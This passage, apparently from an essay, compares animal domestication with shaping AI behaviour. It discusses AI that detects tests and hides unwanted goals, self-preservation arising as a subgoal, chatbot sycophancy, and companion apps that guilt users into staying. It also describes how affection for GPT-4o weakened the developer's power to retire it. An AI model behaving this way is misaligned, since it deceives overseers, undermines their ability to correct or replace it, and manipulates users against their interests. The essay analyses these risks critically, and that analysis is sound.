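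Hendrycks could answer that competing companies will not select carefully. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, yet both industries have become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, and regulators set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its developers do not understand well how it works. But they note that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, despite occasional mishaps such as poisonous potato varieties.

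Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes a popular version of the same case. Customers want friendly and accurate AI, so companies hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or tells people to leave their spouses. The essay concedes that breeding has never worked perfectly, since dogs still bite occasionally and cattle still struggle when people try to kill them. It argues that developers should go further than breeders have and create AI with no instinct for self-preservation, like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants to be eaten.

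Both works make a persuasive case that competition alone need not make AI selfish. But natural selection is only one way for an AI to acquire a wish to survive. Hinton argues that this wish would arise as a subgoal of almost any other goal. Boudry and Friederich mention his argument but set it aside as outside their subject, so their conclusion is narrower than it may appear.

### Breeders who could always say no

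The fox researchers were stronger than their animals throughout, because they kept the foxes in cages and decided which ones bred. In the early years, many of the foxes would have bitten Trut badly, so she wore gloves two inches thick. The researchers paid for much of the experiment by selling the pelts of culled foxes. When the money ran out in the late 1990s, they cut the herd from 700 to 100, even though most of the foxes were friendly by then.

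Fences, ropes and guns have given farmers power over all domestic animals, even bulls. These animals therefore don't show whether docility would last if breeders lost that power. If an AI's good behaviour depended even partly on people being able to correct it, it might behave differently once they could not.

People would also stop being the breeders if AI took over designing its successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection, because such an AI would plan its own development. That is probably true, but the AI would plan by its own criteria, so people would have little reason to find its foresight reassuring, just as wolves would have had little reason to be reassured by the foresight of pug breeders.

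### Behaviour that the breeder never sees

Selection can act only on differences that the selector notices. In 1974, Trut moved into a small house with a tame vixen called Pushinka, who would lie at her feet while she worked. One evening in July, Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at a night guard and barked at him fiercely, stopping when she heard Trut speaking calmly to him. She had never been aggressive towards a person before, and Trut took this as a sign of doglike loyalty. The researchers had bred foxes to be friendly to a person at the cage, and they could not have predicted from that test how a fox would treat a stranger approaching someone she was attached to.

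Pushinka was not trying to mislead anyone, because a fox does not know that a gloved hand is a test or that biting it will keep it from being bred. A capable AI could work this out, and several recent models have shown signs of suspecting that they were being tested.

Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution until the test was over. Regulators approved the cars for years as a result. An AI system could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, if training happened to reward telling tests apart from ordinary use.

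More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate systems, of which 50 misbehave openly and another 10 misbehave only when nobody seems to be checking. A good test removes all 50. Hidden misbehavers then make up 10 of the remaining 950, up slightly from 10 in 1,000, and repeating the test does not reduce that share.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness to survive selection. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks was trying to establish. They add that, for this to be natural selection, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help developers much, because an AI could acquire some other unwanted goal by accident in training and hide it for the same reason.

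The foxes' stress hormones suggest a better kind of check. The researchers chose which foxes to breed by their behaviour, but blood tests showed that the animals had also become physically calmer. Those tests were informative partly because the researchers had not used hormone levels to choose which foxes bred. Developers can examine activity inside a neural network, although they cannot yet interpret most of it. If they trained a model to produce reassuring internal measurements, it might learn to do so without its motives improving, so a measurement is more trustworthy if developers keep it out of the training.

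### Following rules without understanding them

Another case for domesticating AI is philosophical and does not depend on breeding. Some researchers want to build machines that make moral decisions as people do. The objection is that human morality involves more than following rules, because people also ask whether the rules are justified, argue about them and change them. A machine that only applied rules would not be a moral agent in this sense, and trying to build a machine that was one would hold it to a standard it could not meet.

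Dogs offer an alternative model for AI. A guide dog follows rules that it neither wrote nor understands, and people rely on it every day. They expect it not to bite anyone, but they don't expect it to have a moral reason. People train the dog, decide where it may go and hold its owner responsible for any harm. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, but holding an animal legally responsible now seems absurd.

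Applied to AI, this approach would make people responsible for whatever their systems did. The rules would vary with the kind of system, how much its users depended on it, and where they used it. A robot caring for someone with dementia would need stricter limits than one in a warehouse. Some systems, like some animals, would be too dangerous for anyone to keep. People would not hand over to AI decisions that require real moral judgement.

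This is sensible guidance for systems that people can supervise, and it avoids excusing a company because its software made the decision. But owners can be responsible for their dogs because a dog can be put on a lead. Making someone liable for a superhuman AI would give that person a strong reason to be careful beforehand, but no way to restrain the AI afterwards. The argument also assumes that AI cannot question the rules it follows. Current models can already criticise their instructions and propose better ones, whether or not this amounts to the kind of reflection people do.

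### Chatbots that win affection

In Cowen's version of the comparison, nobody has to plan the breeding, because the chatbots that please people most are the ones that spread. This is already happening to some extent, but the results so far are less encouraging than he hoped.

Many people use chatbots for company. In a 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The same year, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked nearly 1,000 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. At the end, the heaviest users tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused heavy use as much as resulted from it.

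People also reward chatbots for flattering them. AI researchers call this sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

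This is a serious problem for the argument that customers will select for good AI. Airline passengers can recognise a crash, but people who receive flattering advice may never find out that it was bad, and may even recommend the chatbot to their friends.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model so sycophantic that it praised absurd business plans and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other training signals that limited flattery. Before the release, users in a trial had liked the new version. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

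Some companion apps also make it harder for people to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 conversations in which users of popular apps said goodbye. In roughly 40 percent, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking longer, largely by making them curious or annoyed. A dog that whines at the door does something similar, but it cannot test different approaches on millions of owners and keep the ones that work.

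Users reacted most strongly when companies took chatbots away. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested. Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 social media posts from the campaign to bring the old model back. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others mourned what they saw as a unique companion. Many were especially angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of replacing it.

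These users' feelings were real, and losing a source of comfort without warning can hurt whether or not the chatbot feels anything. But their affection was poor evidence that the model was good for them, since the same model had needed an urgent fix a few months earlier because it flattered users. Their affection was also no evidence of how a more powerful model would behave. A person who loves a dog has usually seen how it acts when it is hungry, frightened or in pain, and the dog will never become more powerful than its owner. People may come to trust a chatbot while it is weak and extend that trust to much stronger successors.

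Affection can also weaken the breeder's main power, which is to stop keeping an animal that turns out badly. Users' affection for GPT-4o was enough to start a campaign to keep it, which the model does not seem to have organised. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after first trying to.
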